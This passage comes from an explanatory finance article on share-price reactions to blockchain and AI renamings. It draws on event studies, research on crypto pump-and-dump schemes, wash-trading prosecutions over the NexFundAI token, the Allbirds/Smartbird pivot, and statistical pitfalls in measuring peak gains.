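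Investors bid up the speculative companies' shares in the seven days around the filing, according to the published paper, *Riding the blockchain mania* (2019), but most of the gain disappeared over the next 30 days. The existing companies' share prices hardly reacted. Cheng and colleagues think investors wanted to bet on blockchain through ordinary shares, and that there were too few such shares to meet demand. If so, the speculative companies were a poor choice, because a portfolio of their shares followed bitcoin less closely than a portfolio of the existing companies' shares did.

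*I am a blockchain too* (Cahill and colleagues, 2020) found an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day of the announcement in a global sample of 713 blockchain-related announcements. Returns were higher for speculative announcements, for those by smaller companies or American companies, and for those made in late 2017 or early 2018. By contrast, *When Blockchain Creates Shareholder Value* found an average abnormal return of only 0.30% on the day of the announcement for 175 corporate blockchain initiatives between 2015 and 2019. Its sample came from research on operations and supply chains, where blockchain is typically a tool for an existing business.

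Autore, Clarke and Jiang studied 207 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq that announced blockchain investments between October 2008 and March 2018. According to a summary of their May 2019 draft by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, companies at an advanced stage of investment had an average buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) of 32% from five days before the announcement to five days after, compared with 7.3% for companies with only preliminary plans. This looks like the opposite of what Cheng's team found, which was that investors rewarded speculation.

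The two results are compatible because the two teams dated the news differently. Cheng's team dated it from a company's first 8-K filing on the subject. If the company already had a blockchain product, investors may have learned of it long before and priced it in. Autore's team dated it from the first public announcement of the investment, when an advanced project was still news.

### Why some gains lasted longer

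| Study | Companies | First reaction | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and Jain | 10 with new crypto names | Positive for two months | Negative after five months |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 31 with new crypto names, 51 with ordinary ones | 32% in a day, against 5.5% | Unclear in the averages; most companies' gains faded |
| Ji and Jiang | 23 American, mostly without new names | 81% in two days | Down 25 points between days 61 and 250 |
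| Cheng and colleagues | 82 American, first 8-K filing | Strong if speculative, negligible otherwise | Speculative gains mostly gone in 30 days |
| Cahill and colleagues | 713 announcements worldwide | 5% in a day | – |
| CXO Advisory, on Autore and colleagues | 207 on the two main American exchanges | 15% | 10-point reversal within a month |

These reversals differed partly because of what the companies were doing. In the Autore sample, BHARs measured up to 65 trading days after the announcement were 18% for advanced projects and 0.9% for preliminary ones. Advanced projects had lost a little under half of their early gain, and preliminary ones almost all of it. Gains also held up better at companies whose later financial statements confirmed the investment. However, buyers did not have those statements on the day of the announcement, and a company whose price stayed high could more easily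 raise the money to follow through.

Green name changes show a similar pattern over a longer period. Latino's *Surfing the Green Wave* (2023) covers 95 American companies that took environmental names between 2000 and 2022. Only companies with no green business at the time gained from the announcement. Those that then did not change their business substantially underperformed the market.

Bitcoin's price accounts for much of the rest. The usual measure of abnormal returns subtracts the stock market's movement, but these shares had also begun to follow cryptocurrency prices. Bitcoin rose for three months after September 2017, which helped companies that announced then, but it was falling after Christmas. Shares of a company that announced at Christmas would probably have dropped even if investors had judged its plans correctly.

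Nineteen of the 23 American announcements that Ji and Jiang studied came between November 2017 and January 2018. Their later returns therefore largely reflect a single boom and slump, which makes the study's very high statistical significance misleading. Bitcoin's daily movements are still far too small to explain the two-day result, but the later decline of 25 points could easily be mostly due to bitcoin.

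The results also depend on how returns are measured. Cheng's and Autore's teams used buy-and-hold returns, while Ji and Jiang used cumulative abnormal returns (CARs), which add up daily abnormal returns. In Ji and Jiang's study, the two companies that changed their names without any earlier blockchain work had a CAR of −172% between days 61 and 250, even though shareholders can't lose more than 100% of their investment.

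### How this wave differed from the dot-com one

Cooper and colleagues found that the 74% dot-com gain lasted for as long as they followed the companies. In the Cheng sample, most of the speculative gain disappeared within 30 days. Akyildirim and colleagues claim that the blockchain premium lasted longer than the dot-com premium, but this depends on the averages that may be mislabelled.

The faster reversal doesn't show that investors had become wiser, because the dot-com study covered a rising market, whereas blockchain announcements clustered around bitcoin's peak and its price fell soon afterward. Some companies also dropped the label quickly. Fortress Blockchain, for example, took that name in August 2018 and applied to become Fortress Technologies in April 2019.

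Most of the dot-com companies traded on the pink sheets, but many of the blockchain companies were on main exchanges, including all 207 in the Autore sample and at least 19 of the 23 in Ji and Jiang's. Ji and Jiang classed Long Island Iced Tea as over-the-counter, but it was on Nasdaq when it made its announcement.

A main listing gave regulators more power over the companies, since Nasdaq could delist Long Blockchain within months. It also made it easier for shareholders to sell at a profit than on the thinly traded pink sheets. Trading in Long Island Iced Tea rose by 1,000% on the day it announced its rebrand, and Giguiere sold 35,000 shares in under two hours at an average profit of $4.64 each.

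## What do cryptocurrency pump-and-dump schemes show about prices moved by attention alone?

A crowd buying at the same moment can raise an asset's price by 25% or more without any news about its value, but the price usually falls back within a day or two. The best evidence comes from cryptocurrency pump-and-dump schemes, in which organisers buy a coin cheaply, call on a crowd to buy it at a set time, and sell to latecomers.

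When a drinks company takes a blockchain name, buyers may be responding to the word or to the plan behind it, and this ambiguity runs through the evidence on company renamings. Cryptocurrency pumps avoid it because the organisers offer no plan and openly declare that they are going to push up a coin (Dhawan and Putniņš, 2023, *A New Wolf in Town*). Dhawan and Putniņš sorted the messages from 70 randomly chosen pumps and found none in which the organisers suggested that the coin was undervalued.

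The timing of the announcements is also unusually precise. Li, Shin and Wang (2025), in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, matched announcements timed to the second with records of individual trades. Adjusting for the market's own movement had little effect on their results, so the choice of a model for normal returns hardly matters.

Pumps are only a limited comparison for companies that rebrand. A pump has an organiser and is over in minutes, whereas a company that renames itself may be telling investors something true about its plans, and they have months to check. Pumps show how far a price can move when the announcement contains no information about value, but not how much information a particular rebrand contains.

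### One pump, second by second

On 14 November 2018, at least four channels on the messaging app Telegram promoted a coin called BVB. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2019) reconstructs the trades that followed. The coin was supposedly for supporters of the German football club Borussia Dortmund, but nobody had posted on the coin's Twitter account for more than two years.

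Organisers of pump-and-dump schemes recruit members on forums such as Reddit, typically until they have more than 1,000. A few days before the pump, they announce the time, the exchange and the currency members will need, but not the coin, which lets the organisers buy it first. Shortly before one scheme announced its coin, BVB, there were a few small trades in it, which was unusual because hardly anyone traded it.

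The largest channel, Official McAfee Pump Signals, had 12,333 members and named the coin at 19:30:04 GMT. It gave the name in a picture that software would struggle to read, but somebody bought within a second, probably with a bot. Eighteen seconds of buying raised the price from 35 to 115 satoshi (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin). The slowest channel named the coin at 19:30:23, when the price was already at its peak, so members who relied on that channel could not profit.

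The price stayed near its peak for only a few seconds. Three and a half minutes after the start, it was below its opening level, and trading almost stopped.

The loss fell on members who had bought late. From two days before the pump to an hour after it, traders bought about 1.62 million coins with market orders and sold 1.22 million. Xu and Livshits think the difference, about a quarter of the coins bought, was largely held by people who would not sell at a loss.

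Buy orders came to only 1.06 bitcoin and sell orders to 0.58, a gap of roughly $3,000. The announcement had 1,376 views, but there were only 322 trades. About one bitcoin's worth of buying was therefore enough to triple the price of a neglected coin, so a gain of that size is a very poor measure of how many people wanted it.

Larger coins rise less and fall more slowly than smaller ones in these schemes. On 4 July 2018, a group called Big Pump Signal announced the coin Nexus to more than 70,000 followers. The price jumped 52%, according to Li and colleagues. Ten minutes later it had fallen 24.5% from its peak, to about 15% above where it began, and traders had exchanged about $1.5 million worth of the coin.

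### How a pump pays its organisers

If buying raises a price by as much as selling lowers it, a lone manipulator cannot profit, because each sale reverses the price rise from an earlier purchase. Dhawan and Putniņš use a simple model to show that a manipulator can profit when a crowd joins in.

Suppose a coin costs $5, and each purchase raises the price by 20 cents and each sale lowers it by 20 cents. The organisers buy ten coins, which takes the price to $7. They then announce the coin to their group, and 100 members buy one each, which takes the price to $27. Everyone sells in random order and the price returns to $5.

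The members paid between $7.20 and $27, or $17.10 on average. They sold for $15.90 on average, so they lost an average of $1.20 each. The organisers sold at the same average price but had paid only $6.10, so they made $98 on ten coins. The members lost $120 in total, of which $98 went to the organisers and $22 to trading costs.

In general, a member who is no faster than the others should expect to lose

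expected loss = β × (M + 2) / 2

where β is the price change caused by one trade and M is the number of coins the organisers bought beforehand. The size of the crowd does not appear in the formula. A bigger crowd produces a higher peak and a larger profit for the organisers, while the average member loses the same amount.

Some markets now build this mechanism into their software. On pump.fun, a website for launching joke tokens known as memecoins, a formula called a bonding curve raises the price of a new token with each purchase. This makes buying early very valuable, and *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) studies the groups that try to buy first.

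### Thousands of pumps

BVB was a typical target. Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues (2018), in *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes*, found that organisers had promoted more than 300 coins and that obscure, thinly traded ones rose the most. In their 2019 version, they counted nearly 5,000 pumps on the chat services Telegram and Discord. Li and colleagues warn that Hamrick's team inferred when each pump began from the price jump, which may exaggerate the effect. Three other studies avoid this by using the time of the announcement.

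| Study | Pumps | Average price rise | Organisers' or insiders' profit per pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and Livshits | 412 on four exchanges | – | about $3,200 |
| Li and colleagues | 500 on three exchanges | about 25% | about $10,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,496 on PancakeSwap | 114% | about $1,300 |
| Dhawan and Putniņš | 355 on two exchanges | 65% | about $17,000 |

PancakeSwap is a decentralised exchange, where users trade directly from their own digital wallets. Its coins are mostly very small and new, which explains the larger rise and the smaller profit. Different methods probably explain part of the gap between 25% and 65%. Li's team measured every pump one minute after the announcement, when some had already peaked and others were still climbing. Dhawan and Putniņš found that coins took about eight minutes on average to peak.

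The profits are estimates, because most exchanges don't identify traders. Xu and Livshits assumed that organisers bought just before the pump and sold as the price rose. The estimated average profit also differed widely between exchanges, at about $17,000 a pump on Binance, the largest, and $1,400 on Cryptopia, a small one.

The studies agree that prices reverse quickly. Li's team found that most of the initial effect had gone after an hour. Dhawan and Putniņš found that prices returned to their old level within one or two days, often within an hour. The smallest coins may reverse even faster than Li's team measured. When a coin stops trading, the team carries forward its last price, which can stay high only because nobody has tried to sell.

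Pumps raised the prices of even fairly large coins. In the largest fifth of the coins that Li's team ranked by market value, the average coin was worth $144 million, more than the median American listed company at the time, and prices still rose 18% on average. Many companies that rename themselves after a fashionable technology are worth less than $144 million, so a burst of buying could raise their shares 20% or 30% even if nothing about the business had changed.

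### Who wins and who loses

On the three ordinary exchanges, people who bought in the ten minutes before the announcement could earn 17.7% on average by selling ten seconds after it. On PancakeSwap, early buyers made 152%. People who bought after the announcement made money on average only if they bought in the first 20 to 30 seconds.

Li's team also used PancakeSwap's public records to follow individual wallets. Outsiders joined pumps in 88,556 cases. In about 95% of these, the outsider bought more than 20 seconds after the announcement and lost 41% on average. Even the faster outsiders lost 9.5% when the team measured each person's total result in the pump instead of single purchases.

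Organisers sell or give away some of this advantage. A channel called Mega Pump Group sent the coin's name half a second early to members who had recruited at least four people, and 3.5 seconds early to those who had recruited fifty. A few seconds matter when a price can peak in under twenty. Some channels were also consistently slower than others, so their members were repeatedly late.

Many people joined these schemes even though the channels usually had "pump" in their names. Dhawan and Putniņš argue that a rational person with correct beliefs and no speed advantage would stay away. They suggest that some participants are overconfident and think they can sell near the peak, while others enjoy a gamble with a small chance of a large win, as lottery players do. In their regressions, participation rose with measures of both overconfidence and the taste for gambling, and the two effects were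 similar in size.

The wallet data are more direct. People who bought very low-priced coins were more likely to join a pump, which fits a taste for gambling. So were people who traded often, which fits overconfidence. These measures are still indirect, since frequent traders may join more pumps because they spend more time online and see more invitations.

People's reactions to their own results are stronger evidence. Only about 10% of outsiders normally joined the same channel's next pump, but making a profit raised an outsider's chance of joining by about 13 percentage points. Late buyers who had made money lost 4.8% on average in the next pump, compared with 2.6% for those who had lost money. These averages count people who stayed out as earning zero. Li and colleagues conclude that some participants mistake luck for skill.

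Organisers encourage the mistake. They advertised returns averaging 212% on the three ordinary exchanges, far above what the pumps achieved. After a pump, they typically published the lowest and highest prices but not how briefly the highest had lasted. In 27 of the 70 pumps that Dhawan and Putniņš examined, organisers also urged members to hold on so that outsiders would have time to buy, advice that helped the organisers sell first if members followed it.

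Pump members are an unusual group. In an average month, only 0.072% of PancakeSwap's investors took part in a pump, so ordinary shareholders may not be as willing to buy something they know to be worthless.

### What pumping does to the rest of the market

Pumps also seem to make other traders wary. On 24 November 2017, the exchange Bittrex warned customers that it would close the accounts of people who manipulated prices, and many groups immediately cancelled planned pumps. Li's team compared 190 Bittrex coins with similar coins not listed there. After the warning, the Bittrex coins gained 6.3% more over five days and 15.1% more over two weeks, and their trading volume rose 22.5% to 36% more.

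Another exchange, Yobit, instead announced on Twitter on 10 October 2018 that it would pump randomly chosen coins itself. Relative to similar coins on other exchanges, Yobit's coins then fell by 12% to 16% in price and 34% to 44% in trading volume.

Either result alone would be open to doubt. The Bittrex ban, for example, came during the wildest weeks of the bitcoin boom, when a poor match between two groups of coins could produce a gap of several points. But coincidence is less likely to explain both the benefit to Bittrex's coins in 2017 and the harm to Yobit's a year later. The evidence suggests that tolerating manipulation lowers the prices of an exchange's coins by more, and for longer, than a pump raises them.

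### From organised pumps to stock promotions

Crowds can also push up a price without an organiser setting a time. In early 2021, after Reddit users had pushed up the shares of the video-game retailer GameStop, other Reddit groups tried the same with the cryptocurrencies Dogecoin and Ripple. La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021) call these events crowd pumps in *The Doge of Wall Street*. Their software, which uses trading patterns to detect organised pumps within seconds of their start, could also detect crowd pumps with some adjustment. The similarity in trading suggests that a crowd's buying affects prices in much the same way with or without an organiser.

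Share promotions are closer to AI-washing than crypto pump-and-dumps are, because promoters usually tell a false story about the company. They also last much longer, often months, so other news also affects the price. *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street* (Leuz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) studied 470 such schemes using the trading records of more than 110,000 customers of a major German bank. Nearly 8% of active retail investors had taken part in at least one, and they lost nearly 30% on average.

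Some participants in pump-and-dump schemes knew what they were doing. Leuz and colleagues identified several types, including day traders who were speculating and whom they do not regard as victims. For those traders, a warning that a share is being promoted may work as an advertisement. It is therefore risky to treat a jump in a share price as proof that a false claim fooled people, because some buyers may have disbelieved the claim and expected to sell to somebody who believed it.

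### Tokens with an AI theme

Attention to AI rose sharply when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Investors could already buy AI-themed crypto tokens, most of which had no connection to ChatGPT. Saggu and Ante (2023), in *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets*, compared 16 tokens that the data site CoinGecko classed as AI-related with the 15 largest other coins, excluding those designed to hold a fixed value. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, a method that gave more weight to comparison coins whose earlier returns had moved in parallel with those of the AI tokens.

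The AI tokens gained 10.7% to 15.6% more than the comparison coins in the first month, and 35.5% to 41.3% more over two months. In a broader group of 86 tokens that another site classified as "AI and Big Data", the two-month gain was smaller, at 9.8% to 13.2% in the tests that found a significant effect. Google searches helped to explain the AI tokens' prices only after the launch, and the volume of financial news had little influence, which suggests that small investors did most of the buying.

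The comparison has some weaknesses. Small coins often move differently from the largest ones, although the result held when Saggu and Ante used indices that exclude the biggest coins. They also had to drop tokens with incomplete price data, which may have removed some failures. Because the 16 tokens rose in the same weeks, they provide less evidence than 16 independent cases would.

ChatGPT was also real news about AI, and a buyer could reasonably have expected its success to bring customers to a marketplace for AI services, such as the one behind the SingularityNET token. The study therefore can't separate a sensible revaluation from enthusiasm for the word "AI". Its data end in January 2023, too early to show whether the gain lasted.

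The AI tokens' gain lasted much longer than a pump, which may mean that their buyers had better reasons. But attention to ChatGPT also kept growing for months, whereas attention to a pumped coin disappears within minutes. Prices supported by attention should fall when it fades, however long that takes, so lasting two months is weak evidence that a gain was justified.

### Fake attention and the FBI's AI token

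Investors often treat heavy trading as a sign that other people are interested, but trading volume can be bought. In 2024 the FBI created a company and a token called NexFundAI to catch people who sell it. According to The Hacker News (2024), its website described a project at the "intersection between finance and artificial intelligence". The token traded on Uniswap, a decentralised exchange.

Firms known as market makers offered to trade the NexFundAI token with themselves, a practice called wash trading. In October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts announced charges against 18 people and companies, including three market makers accused over the token (*Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation*). Liu Zhou, founder of the market maker MyTrade, agreed to plead guilty. He had told supposed clients that the aim was to find outside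 buyers, because "we have to make [the other buyers] lose money".

An employee of CLS Global explained that the firm's algorithm traded from several wallets so that the buying and selling would look natural. Wash trades made up about 98% of NexFundAI's volume, according to the SEC's complaint as reported in CryptoRank's *CLS Global Fined $425K After 98% Wash Trades in SEC Case*. The U.S. Attorney's Office said that CLS Global pleaded guilty, and that in April 2025 a federal court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from American cryptocurrency markets for three years.

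The NexFundAI case shows that an AI theme was believable enough for a sting, but it provides no evidence that the theme raised the token's price. The market makers' services did not depend on the theme. Prosecutors alleged that ZM Quant, one of the three market makers accused over NexFundAI, and a fourth, Gotbit, also faked trading in Saitama, a token without an AI theme whose market value had once reached $7.5 billion. Trading volume is therefore a poor measure of genuine interest in small tokens, including those with an AI label.

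### QMMM and the promotion of small listed companies

Promotion can also accompany a real corporate announcement. QMMM Holdings, a US-listed digital advertising company based in Hong Kong, announced on 9 September 2025 that it planned to hold $100 million in cryptocurrencies. Its shares opened that day at $14.95 and reached $303, according to The Daily Hodl (2025). They stood at $119.40 when the SEC suspended trading on 29 September.

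Published figures for the rise in QMMM's share price differ because they start from different prices. The Daily Hodl's 698% starts from the opening price. The 959% in Oninvest's *SEC halts QMMM Holdings after three-week 959% surge on crypto treasury announcement* implies a starting price of about $11.27, probably the previous day's close. Anyone who bought at the peak had lost 61% before the SEC suspended trading.

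The SEC's *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2025) cited potential manipulation by "unknown persons" who had recommended QMMM shares on social media. Oninvest found Reddit and WhatsApp posts in which users described unsolicited invitations to buy the shares for a promised profit of 20% to 30%. Unlike the Telegram groups, these promoters presented the purchase as an investment opportunity and did not announce a pump.

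By February 2026 the SEC had suspended trading in 14 foreign companies listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange over similar concerns, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake Up Call* (2026). In December 2025 it allowed Nasdaq to refuse new listings that looked easy to manipulate, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts*.

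An event study would attribute QMMM's first-day jump to its cryptocurrency plan, even if hidden promoters had caused much of it. The same problem affects studies of tiny companies that adopt AI names, because researchers can date the press release precisely but may not know who was telling people to buy.

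## What happens to share prices when companies put AI in their names?

Most companies that have put AI in their names since 2023 seem to have seen little rise in their share prices on the day. Shares in a few very small companies have soared, but the best known of these, the shoe company Allbirds, had lost its entire gain by September 2026. Much of the evidence comes from single cases and from counts by an asset manager and a financial news service, so it is weaker than the event studies of the dot-com and blockchain renamings.

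### Allbirds becomes an AI company

Allbirds made wool sneakers that were popular in Silicon Valley, and investors valued it at about $4 billion when it went public in 2021. In March 2026 it agreed to sell the shoe business for $39 million. By mid-April it was days from closing down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026). Instead it announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. It had arranged to fund the purchase of GPUs with up to $50 million of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

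Allbirds' shares closed 582% higher on 15 April, raising its market value from $22 million to $148 million. Wahba (2026) pointed out in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that the company had never sold an AI product and had no experience with data centres. The week before, it had launched a range of canvas shoes. The extra $126 million would have been a fair price if the AI plan had, for example, a one-in-ten chance of creating a business worth $1.26 billion. Lamont finds a change of that size implausible, given how little new information the company had released.

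The shares' small total value made a big jump more likely. Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly accounts it filed under the name it took in June, reports about 6.2 million shares of the class that trades on Nasdaq at the end of March. At the old price they were worth less than $16 million in total, so a modest amount of buying could move the price a long way.

Lamont adds that Allbirds had everything a meme stock needs because it was a household name and a former stock-market favourite. Meme stocks are shares that crowds of small investors buy largely because other people are talking about them.

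| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change since 14 April | Market value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 April | about $2.50 | – | $22 million |
| 15 April, highest price | $24.31 | about +870% | about $213 million |
| 15 April, close | about $17 | +582% | $148 million |
| 1 September | about $2.50 | about 0% | about $30 million |
| 28 October | $2.14 | about −14% | $25 million |

The highest price comes from Stock Analysis' *Smartbird, Inc (BIRD)*, the September price from Piancey's *The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying* (2026), and the October figures from Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*. The 14 April price and the 15 April closing price are Lamont's market values divided by the 8.76 million shares of both classes that existed at the time.

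A shareholder who owned the stock before the announcement and never sold had roughly broken even by late October. The share was worth $2.14, and the company had declared a special dividend of $0.31 from the sale of the shoe business, for a total of $2.45. Someone who bought at the close on 15 April had lost about 86%, even counting the dividend.

On 17 June the company chose another name, Smartbird. Its shares rose more than 50% that morning before falling back, according to Constantin's *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (2026). wallstreetONLINE's *Dieser Ex-Börsenliebling verkauft sein Geschäft* (2026) put the gain at 39%.

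The effect of the name itself is hard to isolate. Investors had known about the AI plan for two months by then, but the company also announced that it had doubled the note financing to $100 million and hired a new chief executive, Nadia Carlsten, who had launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer. Investors could reasonably have welcomed either piece of news.

### What Smartbird does now

Smartbird's AI business is very small. In April it bought servers containing Nvidia GPUs for about $2.8 million and leased them to a customer for 36 months. The customer's payments, including an option to buy the servers at the end, come to about $3.7 million. Over the lease, Smartbird will collect about $0.9 million more than it paid for the servers. Its overheads in the second quarter alone were $10.7 million.

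Constantin wrote in June that the company had no customers, and Piancey wrote in September that it did "nothing yet". The lease shows that both were slightly too harsh, though it is the only lease in the company's accounts to the end of June.

In a shareholder letter filed as Smartbird's *Form 8-K* (2026), Carlsten wrote that the company had access to more than $200 million of capital. Only $37 million of that was cash. Another $92 million was the unused part of the convertible notes, which the noteholders can choose to buy but do not have to. The remaining $82 million or so was new shares that Smartbird had permission to sell on the market. To raise that $82 million, it would have to sell shares worth more than three times its October market value of $25 million.

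Smartbird still raised money from the price jump. Between late April and the end of June, it sold 2.59 million new shares for $15.4 million after costs, or about $6 each. The shares have since fallen by more than half from that price. The proceeds equalled about 40% of the company's cash at the end of June. In the first-quarter accounts, management had reported substantial doubt that the company could survive another year. It withdrew the warning in the second-quarter accounts, citing the share sales among its reasons.

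A share price can therefore improve a company's prospects even if the buyers who set it were wrong about the business. This makes it harder to judge a renaming by whether the company survived, because some companies may survive on money that the renaming helped them raise.

### Myseum and Algorhythm

Within days of the Allbirds announcement, Myseum, an unrelated social media company, said it would change its name to Myseum.AI. Its shares rose 129%, according to Lamont. Reuters' *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026) gives a rise of almost 150%, probably based on a price from earlier in the day.

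Myseum's case is closer to a pure name change than Allbirds's, because Myseum did not sell its old business or move into an unrelated industry. Its annual revenue was $550, so its sales can't have had much to do with its value before or after the change. But Allbirds shares had risen sixfold a few days earlier, so it is impossible to tell how much buyers were responding to Myseum and how much to Allbirds. Traders who had missed that gain had an obvious reason to look for the next company with a new AI name.

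Shares can fall even when a company changes its business much more, as Algorhythm Holdings did. The maker of karaoke products was called the Singing Machine Company until September 2024, when it announced that it had bought SemiCab, an AI logistics company, and changed its name. Its shares fell more than 37% that month after rising more than 42% in August, so a shareholder lost about 10% over the two months.

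An event study starting on the day of the announcement would have measured only the fall. If some buyers heard about the deal early, the August gain was also part of the announcement's effect. The monthly figures don't show whether any did, and a 42% move in one month could also be ordinary noise for a company of this size.

Algorhythm sold its karaoke business in August 2025 for $4.5 million. Early in 2026, one of its announcements drove down the shares of logistics companies, presumably because investors feared that AI software would take work from those companies. Algorhythm's own shares made no lasting gain. They had fallen in both 2024 and 2025, and by mid-April 2026 they were flat for the year, according to Reuters.

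### How many companies have taken AI names

Lamont found 33 companies on major American exchanges that had changed to AI-related names since 2023: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in 2026 up to the week after Allbirds' announcement. Five in about three and a half months is a rate of about 17 a year, the same as in 2025, so the pace had stopped rising by the time Allbirds made the practice famous.

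Most of these companies were microcaps, and many had followed an earlier trend. The NFT Gaming Company, named after digital collectibles, became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI. Others had been in quite different businesses. TCTM Kids IT Education became VisionSys AI, and Qualigen Therapeutics became AIxCrypto.

Lamont published 11 examples from before Allbirds and knew of no "eye-popping" price rise in any of them. Because this is a fund manager's observation and not an event study, it rules out gains like Allbirds' but not gains of 5% or 10%. Even those would be large compared with the gain of about 3% for New York and American exchange companies that replaced their whole names in the 1970s and 1980s. The two spectacular cases would also dominate any average.

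Investors seem to have reacted less to AI names than they had to internet names, since the 95 dot-com companies gained 74% on average. The comparison is uneven, though, because Lamont's count leaves out the pink sheets, where nearly all of those 95 companies traded. It would therefore miss any similar wave of AI renamings among over-the-counter companies.

A company that adds AI to its name can still have a real business. MultiSensor AI, one of Lamont's examples, used to be called Infrared Cameras. In IT Business Net's *MultiSensor AI Announces Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), the company reported that its largest distribution customer was beginning a 14-site rollout in North America, after earlier programmes in Europe.

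*AI Rebrands* (Farran, 2026), an article for the financial news service Finimize, reported in July that at least 28 US-listed companies had rebranded or pivoted towards AI since 2023. At their peaks, they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before they made the change, a rise of 106%. More than half of that gain had since disappeared, and seven companies were worth less than before the change.

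The two lists overlap, but Lamont counted new names, while Farran included changes of business. The companies in Farran's count were also much larger. If $8.7 billion was a 106% gain, the 28 companies were worth about $8.2 billion beforehand, or $293 million each on average. Allbirds was worth $22 million, and even at its highest price it had gained about $190 million, roughly 2% of the total gain. The 106% must therefore come mainly from a few bigger companies. Farran names one likely candidate, the former cryptocurrency miner Cipher Digital.

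### Why peak gains overstate the effect

A gain measured to the peak is also a poor guide to the effect of a renaming. Investors can't know at the time that a price has peaked, so they can't count on selling there. Farran appears to have added up each company's own peak, and if so, the companies may never have been worth that total on any single day.

The more serious problem is that every volatile share has a peak, even if nothing happens to the company. Suppose a share typically moves 5% a day and has no tendency to rise or fall. A researcher picks its highest price over the past 120 trading days, about six months. It takes three steps to work out how large a gain chance alone should produce.

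Gains are easiest to measure in logarithms, because daily log gains add up instead of compounding as percentage gains do. If daily moves are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of days. A share with a typical daily log move of 0.05 will therefore typically be 0.05 × √120 ≈ 0.55 from its starting point after 120 days, in either direction.

Once the share reaches a given price during the period, it is as likely to finish above that price as below it, because it has no tendency to rise or fall. For every path that finishes above that price, there is an equally likely path that touches it and finishes below. So the chance that the peak exceeds that price is twice the chance that the final price does. The peak gain therefore has the same distribution as the size of the final move in either direction.

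For a bell curve, the average size of a move, ignoring its direction, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the typical move. Putting this together, with σ for the daily movement and T for the number of days:

expected peak log gain = σ × √(2T/π) = 0.05 × √(2 × 120/π) ≈ 0.44

A log gain of 0.44 is a price rise of about 55%. The share price rose this much without any news, and its expected log gain over the whole period is zero.

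The formula assumes that the researcher can see every trade. Using only daily closing prices lowers the expected peak log gain to about 0.41, or 50%. The formula also assumes that the logarithm of the share price has no drift, which means the average price rises slightly. If the average price stays flat instead, the expected peak log gain is about 0.37, or 44%. The problem remains after these changes, and it is much worse for more volatile shares or longer periods.

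| Typical daily move | Peak within 60 trading days | Within 120 | Within 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | +20% | +30% | +46% |
| 5% | +36% | +55% | +88% |
| 8% | +64% | +101% | +174% |

Farran doesn't report how volatile the companies' shares were or how long each one had to reach its peak. A company that changed its name in early 2023 had more than three years, while one that did so in June 2026 had a few weeks. Chance could plausibly account for half of the 106%, or more if most of the companies were as volatile as microcaps usually are.

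The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the effect later wore off. A share chosen at its peak will usually fall afterwards. In the example above, the expected log gain at the end is zero, so on average the share loses all of its peak gain. A loss of more than half the peak gain would therefore be expected even without an AI story.

Farran's other figure supports the opposite conclusion. Only seven of the 28 companies ended up worth less than when they started, while about half would be expected to by chance. If the companies' prices moved independently, a result that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This suggests that many of them kept some of their gains, although it doesn't show that the new name was the reason.

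AI-related shares rose during these years, which would have lifted many of the companies anyway. Market value also rises when a company sells new shares, even if the share price stays the same. In late summer, Smartbird's share price was back at its level before the first announcement, but its market value was about $8 million higher, mostly because there were more shares. The count may also omit companies that collapsed and left the exchange.

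A fair measurement would use dates chosen in advance, such as one day, one month and one year after each announcement. It would then subtract the return on similar AI companies and report the median as well as the mean. Allbirds would show a large gain after one day. Six months later it would be slightly below its starting price, and the measurement would leave out its peak of $24.31.

### Former crypto miners with AI customers

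Cryptocurrency miners have a much better claim to be AI companies than a shoe company does, because mining and AI computing both need a large electricity supply and buildings that can power and cool thousands of machines. Farran finds their move into AI more convincing than the other pivots because the largest cloud companies want to rent the miners' capacity.

CoreWeave has had the greatest success. It began in 2017 as an ethereum miner and closed that business a few years later. When it joined Nasdaq in 2025 as a cloud provider, investors valued it at $23 billion. According to Reuters, its shares rose more than 85% that year and another 64% by mid-April 2026, which together roughly tripled their price. These gains don't show how share prices react when a company announces a change of business, because CoreWeave was still private when it gave up mining.

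CoreWeave's bid for Core Scientific is better evidence of what miners' sites are worth than a day of excited buying after a press release, because CoreWeave had worked with the equipment as a customer. Core Scientific emerged from bankruptcy in January 2024 and began to provide CoreWeave with infrastructure it had been using to mine bitcoin. CoreWeave then tried to buy the whole company, and Core Scientific's shareholders turned the offer down in 2025.

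Northern Data, a German data-centre company that also used to mine cryptocurrency, reported revenue of about €59 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from €8 million a year earlier (Northern Data Group, 2026). It credited better prices and heavy use of its GPUs, and raised its forecast for the year to between €190 million and €210 million. Even so, its cash fell from €40 million to €24 million during the quarter, so it remains under financial strain despite having paying customers.

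Other miners' share prices are harder to interpret because they also depend on bitcoin's price. Hut 8's shares have gained every year since 2023. Reuters attributes this to bitcoin's price as well as to demand for data centres, so investors who bought Hut 8 as an AI company may have earned part of their return from cryptocurrency.

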